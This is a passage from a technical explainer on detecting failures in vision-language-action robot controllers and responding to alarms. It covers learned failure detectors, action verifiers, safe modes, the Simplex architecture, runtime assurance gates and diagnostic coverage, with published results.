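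Other detectors compare the actions that the VLA proposes. They can sample several actions for the same image and measure how much they differ, or check whether two successive chunks of actions agree where they overlap in time. If the first chunk would move the arm left at a given moment and the next would move it right, the VLA may be failing. These comparisons need no examples of failure, but sampling many actions slows the robot down.

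A detector can also estimate how much of the task remains and compare this with the elapsed time. A robot that has used most of the time the task usually takes but still appears to be at the beginning is probably stuck.

Researchers often set the alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to scores from successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs should cause a false alarm. The threshold can also change during a run, because a score that is normal near the end of a task may indicate a failure at the start.

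### Reading failure from activations

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a single detector on several tasks and tests it on others, because a general-purpose robot will receive tasks for which nobody has recorded any failures. The detector uses activations from the VLA's final layer, just before the VLA converts them into actions. Each run is labelled only as a success or a failure, without the time at which it went wrong.

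SAFE comes in two versions. The cumulative version gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. The other uses an LSTM, a type of network that retains information from earlier steps. Both are small enough to train in about a minute and add less than a millisecond to each of the VLA's computations.

The researchers tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. In LIBERO-10, they held three of the ten simulated tasks out of the training data and ran each task 50 times. They also held out three of 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, where the tasks included putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. In SimplerEnv, a second simulator, they held out one of four tasks for each of two robots. The table gives the AUROC of the cumulative version.

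| VLA and setting | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

On new tasks with the real arm, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one only 64% of the time. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were more varied and their failures less alike. In simulation, many failures looked similar, with the arm freezing or moving erratically out of view.

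SAFE still did better than the alternatives. It averaged 0.78 on new simulated tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best method based on distances between activations and at most 0.62 for methods based on token probabilities. The best measure of disagreement among ten sampled actions scored 0.71, and drawing those samples made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

LIBERO stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue until the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would appear to detect failures perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers scored all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

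The limit on false alarms was also less reliable on new tasks, because the thresholds came from familiar ones. In three of the five settings, successful runs triggered more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed.

### Finding the point where a run goes wrong

If a robot carries the jug correctly for 15 seconds and then drops it, SAFE's training labels the whole run a failure, including those first 15 seconds. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this teaches the detector to treat many normal actions as signs of failure.

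Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same kind of label but a different training objective. The first part compares a failed run with a successful one by their highest scores:

loss = max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

Here m is the margin by which the failed run's highest score should exceed the successful run's. If m is 0.5 and those scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.2, and training continues to push them apart. The detector needs to find only one suspicious moment in the failed run, so the first 15 seconds can keep a low score.

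The second part treats the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and trains the detector to give higher scores after that step than before it. For OpenVLA, this estimated start came on average 41.7% of the way through a run, close to the 40.1% average when GPT-5.2 marked the failures on video, though the two may have differed on individual runs.

The table compares the detectors on new tasks by balanced accuracy, which counts failed and successful runs equally. SAFE is again the cumulative version.

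| VLA and setting | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | 87.8% | 97.2% |

When Park and colleagues trained their detector with the failure label on every step instead, its balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 fell by about 19 percentage points, which is good evidence that the labels were a weakness. The results on the real arm are less certain because each new-task test had only one task and 40 runs.

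### Comparing progress with the clock

Both detectors need recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect on a real robot. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used only successful runs for training. They labelled each moment with the share of the run still to come, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, then learned to estimate this share. The failure score is:

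score = estimated share remaining − (1 − time elapsed / average length of a successful run)

Suppose moving the jug normally takes 20 seconds. After 12 seconds, 40% of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never causes an alarm.

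The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 for telling failed runs from successful ones on 600 simulated runs with π0.5, compared with 0.93 for SAFE. Both scored about 0.90 on new tasks. SAFE was better at judging single moments within a run, scoring 0.87 on new tasks compared with 0.79 for the probe. The probe takes only 0.026 milliseconds per estimate.

Results on a real arm depended heavily on the task. The AUROC for single moments was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets without spilling any, but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, much worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations hardly change. However, the AUROC for pouring was 0.84 when the training data excluded that task, so the figures may be unstable with only 20 test runs per task.

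### Judging an action before the robot moves

A detector that waits for signs of trouble may be too late to prevent damage. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each proposed chunk of five actions before the robot carries it out. Its verifier receives the instruction, camera image, joint readings and proposed actions, and estimates the probability that the chunk is valid. If the probability is too low, the VLA has to propose another chunk.

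The training labels come from a critic, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how well a task is likely to go from a given state. A chunk scores well if its reward plus the critic's estimate for the state afterwards exceeds the estimate for the state before. Sun and colleagues lower the score if the run fails soon after the chunk, because a bad grip may not cause a drop until several steps later. They label chunks that score below a fixed threshold as invalid.

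On about 100,000 test chunks, the verifier accepted 2.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. About 5% of the chunks in the original training data were invalid. At that proportion, nearly half of the rejected chunks would be valid. A mistaken rejection does little harm if the VLA can quickly propose something else.

In simulation, the verifier raised a weak VLA's average success rate on four sets of tasks from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several proposals did not consistently improve success, so the gain came from the verifier's judgments. On six tasks that the VLA already handled well, success rose from 86.5% to 90.7%. Each check took about 184 milliseconds, and the checks and extra proposals together raised the average decision time from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds.

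If the verifier rejects five proposals, the system still carries out the one with the best estimated outcome. It also leaves the first 20 steps of each run unchecked.

### How early the warning comes

Warning time is the interval between an alarm and the event it is supposed to prevent. Published warning times are hard to compare because researchers measure them relative to different events.

| Detector | Reference point | Reported timing |
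|---|---|---|
| SAFE | When a person watching the video would step in | Often earlier in simulation |
| Hide-and-Seek | The first irreversible mistake, as marked by GPT-5.2 | Earlier by 2% to 8% of the run, on average |
| Progress Probes | The start of the run | After 60% of the run, on average |
| Pre-VLA | The start of the proposed actions | Before the robot carries them out |

None of these studies measures the time before contact. For a 30-second run, Hide-and-Seek's average warning would come about 0.6 to 2.3 seconds before the first irreversible mistake. If that mistake is touching an object and the arm is descending at 0.10 m/s, a 0.6-second warning comes 6 cm before contact. But the average includes only failures the detector caught, and it can hide late alarms.

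Park and colleagues also measured SAFE against GPT-5.2's reference points. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the cumulative version raised alarms too late by an average of 27% of the run's length, or about eight seconds in a 30-second run. SAFE's own results look better partly because its reference point could be later. For example, if a robot got stuck, the people marking the videos waited a few seconds before recording a failure.

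With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, before the robot had done anything visibly wrong. It may have recognised starting scenes or tasks that π0-FAST usually fails at, in which case these alarms were useful forecasts but did not detect errors. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

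Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several detectors with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. Halfway through the run, the progress probe had caught 19% of the failures and SAFE's LSTM version had caught 37%. By the end, the probe had caught 64% and the LSTM version 72%. A developer who needs an alarm in the first half of a task would therefore miss most failures with either detector.

A detector that raises the alarm too often can also have a long average warning time. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise the last steps before a failure. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. In the failed runs, the probe separated the 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The test runs used the same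 tasks and starting positions as the training runs, which may account for part of this result.

The probe did much worse when the researchers shifted the image instead of covering it, with an AUROC of 0.689. It also gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run with unaltered images. Some of those may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 unaltered runs in the main test failed. None of the 100 runs with changed colours failed, which is odd given how many unaltered runs did, and Mahato and Ren do not explain it.

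When the robot paused at each warning, the probe gave about ten warnings per run on the covered images, on average 182 steps before the failure. The probe had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps, so many of the earlier warnings were probably false alarms or reactions to the black rectangle. A warning time is therefore hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

A detector that reads activations also gets no new evidence while the robot carries out a chunk of actions, because the VLA has not yet processed another image.

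### Finding out what went wrong

A high failure score does not show whether the VLA misread the scene, the VLA chose the wrong step or the robot lost its grip. In FDIR terms, the score detects a fault but does not isolate it. Developers could use a separate VLM to watch the robot and identify the fault.

*Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* (2026) introduces VLA-FixBench, a dataset of robot failures in perception, planning and control. People labelled the stage of the task, the type of fault, and where and when a correction should happen. The researchers tested 20 VLMs and concluded that current models are still limited in helping robots recover reliably.

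They also replaced the VLM with human experts, which improved success rates by 13% in LIBERO and by 35% on real robots. The experts both diagnosed the faults and guided the corrections, so these gains are an upper limit for the whole process, not for isolation alone.

*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) separates the steps of diagnosis more finely. Its benchmark of 500 recorded runs has an easier part, with closed questions about whether and where a failure occurred, and a harder part, in which the VLM must explain the cause in its own words. A robot also needs this explanation because a missed grasp may call for another attempt, while a misidentified object does not.

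VLMs are not fully reliable even at judging whether a robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 real attempts from 14 sources and found an average balanced accuracy of 77%. Detectors trained specially for this task did worse than general-purpose models. Diagnosing a failure is probably harder, and Tang and colleagues' factory robot usually got the diagnosis wrong.

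A VLM can also be too slow to monitor every movement. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, as a monitor. It took 2.3 seconds per judgment and reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, while Hide-and-Seek took a millisecond and reached 84%. A developer could use the fast detector to flag failures, then use a larger VLM to identify the cause once the robot has stopped.

### The wrong task, done smoothly

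Suppose the VLA mistakes a bottle of vinegar for the jug and puts the vinegar on the shelf. The run has failed, but the arm has not frozen, slipped or missed its grasp. A progress probe might well estimate that the task is on schedule, since the robot reached, lifted and placed an object in the usual time.

A detector trained on failures has a better chance if its training data include such runs and the activations reflect the mismatch between the instruction and the object. If the VLA has mistaken the bottle for the jug, the activations may closely resemble those of a successful run. The detector could then miss the error in a common-cause failure, because it relies on the same internal values that produced the wrong movement. Park and colleagues acknowledge that activations may not fully capture perceptual failures and suggest adding camera images to the detector's input.

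Pre-VLA's verifier uses the image, and its training labels depend on rewards from a simulator that has the true identity of every object. It could therefore learn to reject a reach towards the wrong bottle. But in operation it can identify objects only from the camera image, so it may confuse the same two objects that the VLA confuses.

The published results do not show whether a detector can catch a wrong-object grasp when the robot otherwise moves smoothly. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the robot grasps the wrong object but then drops it and stalls, so the alarm could be a response to the wrong choice or to the drop and stall. Mahato and Ren's software logs wrong-object grasps as a separate type of failure, but their results combine all the types. A direct test would use only runs in which the robot smoothly delivers the wrong object, and report how many the detector catches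 before the grasp.

Whether a detector flags the kitchen cases also depends on what counts as failure. If a VLA moves the jug of bleach to the shelf as instructed, the run is a success, and a perfect failure detector would raise no alarm. A run that breaks the glass bowl would also count as a success if the label depends only on where the jug ends up. Developers can choose stricter labels. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to pick up a blue spoon without pushing a brown one off the plate.

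Even with a strict label, the detector may not respond to the bowl in time. If the VLA has not registered the glass, its activations may look normal until the jug makes contact and the arm no longer moves as expected. In case A, the VLA reaches for a mug that is not there and closes its gripper on nothing. In simulation, SAFE caught missed grasps only after the robot had moved on to the next step.

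Activations might be more useful for perception if developers used them to recover what the VLA has encoded about the scene. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite earlier studies that decoded object states from a VLA's activations. If a probe were trained to estimate the jug's position, a program could compare that estimate with the depth camera's measurement, and the difference would be an ordinary residual. The developer would need training examples with known positions, and a separate probe for obstacles, since the jug's position doesn't show whether there is a bowl underneath it.

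## Safe modes and other responses to an alarm

When a consistency check or a failure detector raises an alarm, the robot can stop, hand over to a simpler controller, follow a backup plan, or carry on more cautiously while it gathers evidence. The best choice depends on what the robot is doing and on whether the response relies on the scene description that may be false.

### What safe mode assumes

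Safe mode is standard practice on spacecraft. When the onboard software detects a serious fault, a typical spacecraft stops its task, switches off nonessential instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. In July 2015, NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode ten days before its Pluto flyby because its main computer had overloaded. Controllers restored normal operation within a few days, and the flyby went ahead.

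Safe mode works under three conditions:

- A safe state exists, in which the machine can wait without causing or suffering harm.
- The machine can reach that state in time.
- It can get there without using the signal that may be wrong.

A spacecraft cruising between planets usually has a safe state it can enter after a fault. It has nothing to hit, and its batteries give it time to turn toward the Sun, which simple light sensors can find even if the main navigation system has failed. But no safe state exists during the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit, because it would fly past the planet if it shut down its engine. Engineers therefore often program the spacecraft to continue such a burn after a fault.

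The table applies the conditions to four robots whose scene description has triggered an alarm.

| Robot | Safe state | Time to reach it | Can it do without the scene description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary arm, empty gripper | Staying still | None | Yes |
| Arm holding a full jug | Holding still for a while, then putting the jug down | A fraction of a second to stop, longer to put the jug down | To stop, yes. To find a free surface, no |
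| Walking humanoid | Standing on both feet | At least until the end of the step | On a flat floor, yes. On stairs or among obstacles, probably not |
| Vehicle in traffic | Parked off the road, or sometimes stopped in its lane | Several seconds | To brake, yes. To pull over, no |

Only the stationary arm fully meets all three conditions. A humanoid that cuts motor power mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone. The arm with the jug can stop quickly, but it can't hold the jug forever, and the VLM that failed to detect the glass bowl may be the only component that can find somewhere to put the jug down.

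Stopping also leaves the robot in contact with whatever it was touching. An arm that freezes while the jug is resting on the bowl may keep pressing on the glass, and one that has trapped someone's hand will keep it trapped. Backing away along the path the arm has just travelled is often better. The robot needs only a record of its joint angles to do this, but someone may have reached into that space in the meantime.

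### How far a robot moves before it stops

Whether a robot can stop in time depends on its speed v, the delay t before it starts to brake, and its deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

An arm moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs about 0.06 m to stop. If the alarm takes 0.1 seconds to trigger, the arm travels another 0.05 m before braking, for a total of 0.11 m. If the alarm takes 0.8 seconds, the arm travels 0.4 m before braking, for a total of 0.46 m.

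Some alarms take much longer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) timed several models for use on a drone. The table shows how far the kitchen arm would travel at 0.5 m/s during each delay.

| Source of the alarm | Delay | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and small language model on the drone | 0.05 s | 0.09 m |
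| GPT-3.5 over the internet, with step-by-step reasoning | 3.1 s | 1.6 m |
| GPT-4 over the internet, with step-by-step reasoning | 18.9 s | 9.5 m |

Both GPT models are now old, but delays of seconds remain common when a large model has to reason about an image. A developer who can't shorten the delay can slow the arm down. An arm that must stop within 0.10 m can move at up to about 0.46 m/s if the delay is 0.1 seconds, but at only 0.12 m/s if the delay is 0.8 seconds.

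A full jug makes stopping harder. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the liquid by about 11 degrees, which raises it by 1 cm at the edge of a jug 10 cm wide. Sloshing can raise it further. Braking at 0.5 m/s² would cut the rise to a quarter but increase the stopping distance with the faster alarm from 0.11 m to 0.30 m.

### The Simplex architecture

A robot can stay safe without stopping if it has a second controller that engineers understand well. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a capable controller normally runs the machine and may be a neural network. A simple, trusted controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them according to a rule. The rule must transfer control while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe.

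Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. One balances a rod upright at the end of a rotating arm. The state x contains two angles and the speeds at which they change, and the monitor calculates an instability index from it:

index = xᵀPx

The index is zero when the rod is balanced. The researchers chose the matrix P so that, by their estimate, the simple controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. If the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the simple controller. It returns control to the neural network only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. When someone pushed the rod hard, it nearly fell under the network's control, and the simple controller restored its balance.

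This rule checks only the current state, so a bad command from the network could carry the rod past the point of recovery before the next check. The monitor should test the predicted next state instead. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because computing time was limited and their boundary was already conservative. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

Nobody has an equation like this for a cluttered kitchen, but their other system, a small wheeled rover that drives along a corridor, is closer to that setting. The rover has a camera and a lidar. The trusted side uses only the lidar, because cameras depend on lighting and estimate distance less accurately. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the trusted side limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it until a person allows it to continue.

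A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's top speed to 2 m/s, the monitor repeatedly limited the speed, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

Neither test involved a false scene description. The rover's network steers by the same lidar distances as the trusted side, and the camera is used only to detect a QR code at the end of the corridor. A pane of glass could therefore give both controllers wrong distances. The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front one because larger zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only 2 m wide.

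Researchers now often propose Simplex for robots that run on large general-purpose models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as a layer to handle whatever testing and verification did not anticipate. But *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on such models typically lack the certified region of operation and the verified fallback with formal switching conditions that Simplex requires.

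### What the trusted controller can rely on

A trusted controller offers little protection if it gets its information from the component it is meant to guard against. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, worked out which information it can safely use in a self-driving car. Their trusted layer finds obstacles with a conventional lidar program and brakes if the neural network has missed one. The program is certain to detect an obstacle if its height y and distance x satisfy

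y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program. Since small obstacles are detectable only at close range, this also sets the highest speed at which the car can be sure of stopping.

The researchers represent the car's software as a graph in which errors travel along the arrows from one module to the next. They show that the trusted layer must not use anything upstream of the network's obstacle detector. For example, both detectors might receive images from the same faulty preprocessing program. If the fault has a 50% chance of corrupting the trusted detector, and an error in the network's detector has a 90% chance of reaching the planner, the car is unprotected in 45% of such cases, compared with none if the trusted detector had a separate input.

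The trusted layer can use the network's lane markings because the obstacle detector does not depend on them. It can then brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only release the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignore the rest. The guarantee holds only if the lane markings are correct, the sensors work, and obstacles do not move towards the car. It covers whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, so a kitchen robot with the same protection could detect the jug but would still pour the bleach.

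By the same reasoning, the kitchen arm's fallback should use joint angles, wrist forces and depth measurements, but not an area of the counter that the VLM has identified as free. The depth camera is independent of the VLM, but it still measures glass poorly.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, put a number on what such blind spots cost. They study a gate that approves or rejects each action a model proposes and switches to a certified fallback after a rejection. Suppose the robot has to decide whether to lower the jug onto a shelf. Let α be the chance that the gate approves when a bowl is there, and β the chance that it refuses when the shelf is empty. The third quantity, δ, measures how far the sensor readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the robot can always tell them apart.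 Then:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

If a glass bowl doesn't affect the readings, δ is 0. A gate that lets the robot use 90% of empty shelves must then also approve at least 90% of the shelves with a bowl. A better decision rule can't change this, but a slow touch with the empty gripper would provide better evidence, raising δ and allowing both kinds of error to fall.

Retries can also weaken a gate. If the gate approves 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, a model that proposes ten unsafe actions in a row has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. With fifty, the chance is 92%. Pre-VLA, the verifier that requests up to five proposals from a VLA, accepted 2% of invalid ones. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 10% chance of approving at least one of five invalid proposals.

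Wan and colleagues recommend that the gate certify a set of actions as safe, with a limit on the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. The model can then choose freely from the set, and developers can replace the model without repeating the safety analysis. The chance of an accident is at most the sum of the limits for each decision plus the risk that the fallback fails. For example, with 200 decisions at 0.01% each and a 1% risk from the fallback, the total is at most 3%.

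### Keeping a way out open

A large model might choose a better response than a fixed rule, but the robot may have no safe options left by the time the model answers. Sinha and colleagues designed AESOP to prevent this on a drone that delivers packages. It works in four steps:

1. During normal flight, a planner makes sure that the drone can still reach at least one place of safety, such as an open field.
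2. A small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with those from earlier flights. If nothing similar is on record, it raises an alarm.
3. A larger language model then decides whether the drone should continue or use one of its escape routes.
4. While the larger model works, the drone follows a path that all the available escape routes share, so none of them becomes impossible.

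The drone usually slows down while it waits, so false alarms cause fairly little disruption. In one real flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but the larger model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

With a planner that allowed for the language model's delay in answering, the drone reached the place of safety the model had chosen in all 500 simulated scenarios. It succeeded in 23% of cases with an earlier planner that prepared escape routes but ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that looked for a route only after the model had answered. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but not for the quality of the model's choices. In a separate test on descriptions of unusual situations, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

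The simulation also allowed the model at most 1.5 seconds to answer, while GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average in the hardware measurements. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do if the answer comes too late.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which does most of its slow reasoning before an alarm. While a drone is flying normally, a VLM looks for possible refuges, such as empty flat roofs. Another model lists general dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". After an alarm, a fast program rejects places whose descriptions are too similar to one of these dangers, and a planner finds a route around those places.

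Finding the refuges took 5.8 seconds, and listing the dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, the drone took about 0.01 seconds for each safety assessment and 1.3 seconds to plan the route. The accuracy of the assessments depended heavily on the model used to compare descriptions. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best of three models reached a balanced accuracy of 90%, while the others reached 73% and 66%.

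Both systems only partly meet the third condition for safe mode because they interpret the scene through a text description. If the object detector misses the people on a roof, the comparison with "Near Human" cannot detect them. The VLM in FORTRESS also sometimes suggested landing spots near people or cars, which the later check had to reject.

A kitchen robot could use the same idea with less risk. Before it lifts the jug, it could choose a clear patch of counter, test it with the depth camera and a light touch, and reserve it for putting the jug down if anything goes wrong. A person could still put something there while the arm is moving, so the robot would have to check the patch again before using it.

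### A safety layer that made driving worse

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested safety layers on LMDrive, a VLA that drives a simulated car. They ran each version five times on 16 routes and gave it a driving score out of 100, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. In some versions, they also gave the VLA more detailed text about its surroundings, such as the distance to a pedestrian about to cross its path.

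One safety layer, a Simplex monitor, was supposed to hand control to a rule-based driver if the VLA planned to go straight after an instruction to turn, or if it pressed the accelerator and the car didn't move. The other layer applied the emergency brakes whenever a collision appeared less than two seconds away. The table gives the scores for a fine-tuned version of LMDrive.

| Setup | Driving score |
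|---|---|
| VLA alone | 32.5 |
| With the Simplex monitor | 33.2 |
| With emergency braking | 22.0 |
| With detailed text | 40.5 |
| With detailed text and the Simplex monitor | 35.7 |

The Simplex monitor did not help. Without the detailed text, the score rose by 0.7 points, which is well within the variation between runs, and with the text it fell by 4.7 points. The monitor never switched controllers in the 96 runs for which the researchers logged its decisions, so the experiment does not show whether the rule-based driver would have done better than the VLA.

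Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to another part of the safety software, which limited steering and acceleration at all times. The detailed text led the VLA to swerve earlier and more sharply around hazards, and the limit cut these manoeuvres short. This explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without the limit, and the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

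Emergency braking reduced the score by about a third. The car repeatedly stopped for collisions that were not about to happen, then got stuck and ran out of time. The extra stops did not make its driving safer, since its penalties for collisions and violations also increased.

### The case against stopping by default

Stopping is simple and, for most robots, needs no scene description. But if other people depend on the robot to keep going, stopping shifts risk to them. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision behind it, and San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that stationary driverless taxis had blocked its crews. A robot that stops while holding a hot pan leaves someone else to deal with the pan. If false alarms keep interrupting the robot, people may also switch off the monitor.

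For these reasons, developers may program a vehicle to pull over instead of stopping where it is. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how pulling over can go wrong. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and released the findings in January 2024. They show that the taxi's software misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Cruise had already recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

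Pulling over safely requires knowing what the car has hit and whether anything is in the way, and in this case the software was wrong about both. The taxi had already stopped, and it could have stayed there without interpreting the scene any further. The taxi would have blocked the lane, but a person could have looked under it before anyone moved it.

Whether a robot should move after an alarm therefore depends on what could be close to it. A vehicle that detects a sensor fault on an open motorway has good reason to leave the lane. After an impact, it should stay still unless evidence independent of the suspect software shows that moving is safe. Similarly, if the kitchen arm detects an unexpected contact, it shouldn't use the same list that left out the bowl to look for a new place to put the jug.

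### Responses short of a full stop

Many alarms need a milder response than safe mode. In case A, where the VLM reports a mug that is not there, the arm can wait a few seconds while the camera takes another image from a different angle. If the depth data still show a bare counter, the robot can remove the mug from its list and carry on.

A robot can also refuse an instruction that rests on a false premise. Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What? Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Reject the Impossible*, trained a VLA on pairs of valid instructions and instructions that mention missing objects. Under their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), the model responds to a false instruction by pointing out the problem and, where possible, suggesting an alternative, instead of reaching for something else. It detected far more false instructions than VLAs without this training.

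IVA would help if someone asked for a mug when there was none. It would help less in case A, because the instruction to move the jug is valid and the false mug comes from the VLM. The model also uses the camera image to judge whether an object is missing, so it might refuse to fetch a glass bowl that is there.

For the bowl in case B, slowing down and limiting force are more useful. The wrist sensor normally carries the full weight of the jug, and its reading drops when the bowl takes some of that weight. Suppose the arm needs 0.05 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². At 0.10 m/s, it pushes the jug down another 7.5 mm after contact, which could well break the glass. At 0.02 m/s, it moves only about 1 mm. The robot can travel quickly through open space and slow down for the last few centimetres, where overlooking an object would do the most damage.

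These limits do not depend on an alarm, so they still work when every check has missed the bowl. But a fixed limit can also hinder a good evasive movement, as the steering limit in the driving experiment suggests. A force limit low enough to protect thin glass might prevent the arm from opening a stiff cupboard, so developers may need different limits for different skills.

In case C, the robot should wait to pour until someone has confirmed what is in the jug, because pouring can't be undone once somebody drinks from the glass. Moving more slowly would not help, since the robot would still pour the bleach. It can move the jug before the contents are confirmed, because that is reversible. If nobody answers, it can leave the jug on the shelf.

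### Language models that plan the recovery

Once the machine is stable, a language model may have time to work out what to do next. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tried this in simulations of industrial plants, including one that mixes liquids from several tanks. A monitor first identifies the fault, such as a failed pump. One language model then picks a recovery path from a map of the plant's permitted states, and another chooses the pumps and valves to operate. A simulator tests the plan, and ordinary software checks the result against the plant's safety limits. If the plan fails, the models receive an explanation and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over.

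In the mixing plant, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and took 33 seconds on average. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 runs and took 41 seconds. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but it often switched on the main pump even when that pump had deteriorated. In other runs, it chose a detour around a part of the plant that still worked. Asking it to try again corrected only some of these errors.

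Half a minute is far too long for an arm that is about to hit something, but may be acceptable for one holding a jug still. The results also depend on the monitor correctly identifying the fault, which Tang and colleagues' factory robot usually failed to do.

If a kitchen robot uses the same method, the simulator is another weak point. The plant's simulator comes from engineering data about its tanks, pumps and valves, but a kitchen simulator, like a digital twin, may inherit the VLM's errors. A plan to lower the jug onto the glass bowl could then pass every check.

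## How much risk the checks remove, and how to test them

A developer who has added depth checks, monitors and a safe mode to a robot still has to estimate how many dangerous errors will get through. The standard method among engineers who build protective systems for machines is to start with each component's failure rate and subtract the failures that automatic tests catch.

### Diagnostic coverage

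Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect:

DC = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, gives the example of a circular saw that has to stop when someone opens its door. One switch detects the open door, and a contactor, a heavy-duty electrical switch, cuts the power. The table shows the failure rates if someone opens the door once a minute for 16 hours a day.

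| Component | Dangerous failures per million hours | DC | Undetected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door switch | 0.2 | 60% | 0.08 |
| Contactor | 2.0 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Both | 2.2 | 74% | 0.58 |

The tests increase the average time between undetected dangerous failures from about 50 years to about 200. Adding a second contactor reduces the rate of these failures to 0.13 per million hours, if one cause in ten disables both contactors at once.

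Engineers can count a failure as detected only if the machine then goes into a safe state, or if someone can repair it before it is next needed.

For a robot, diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous errors that the checks catch in time to prevent harm. It can be much lower than the detection rate. Suppose a VLM gives ten false descriptions, two of which could lead to an injury. A detector that flags the eight harmless ones and one of the dangerous ones has a detection rate of 90% but a diagnostic coverage of 50%.

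### What the calculation assumes

Schneider Electric's glossary entry *diagnostic coverage* quotes the definition in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. That definition covers only hardware failures. Engineers deal with design and software mistakes separately, mainly through rules for development and testing. A VLM that reports a mug that isn't there has not had a hardware failure, so a developer who applies the diagnostic coverage formula to it is extending the formula beyond the failures it was defined for.

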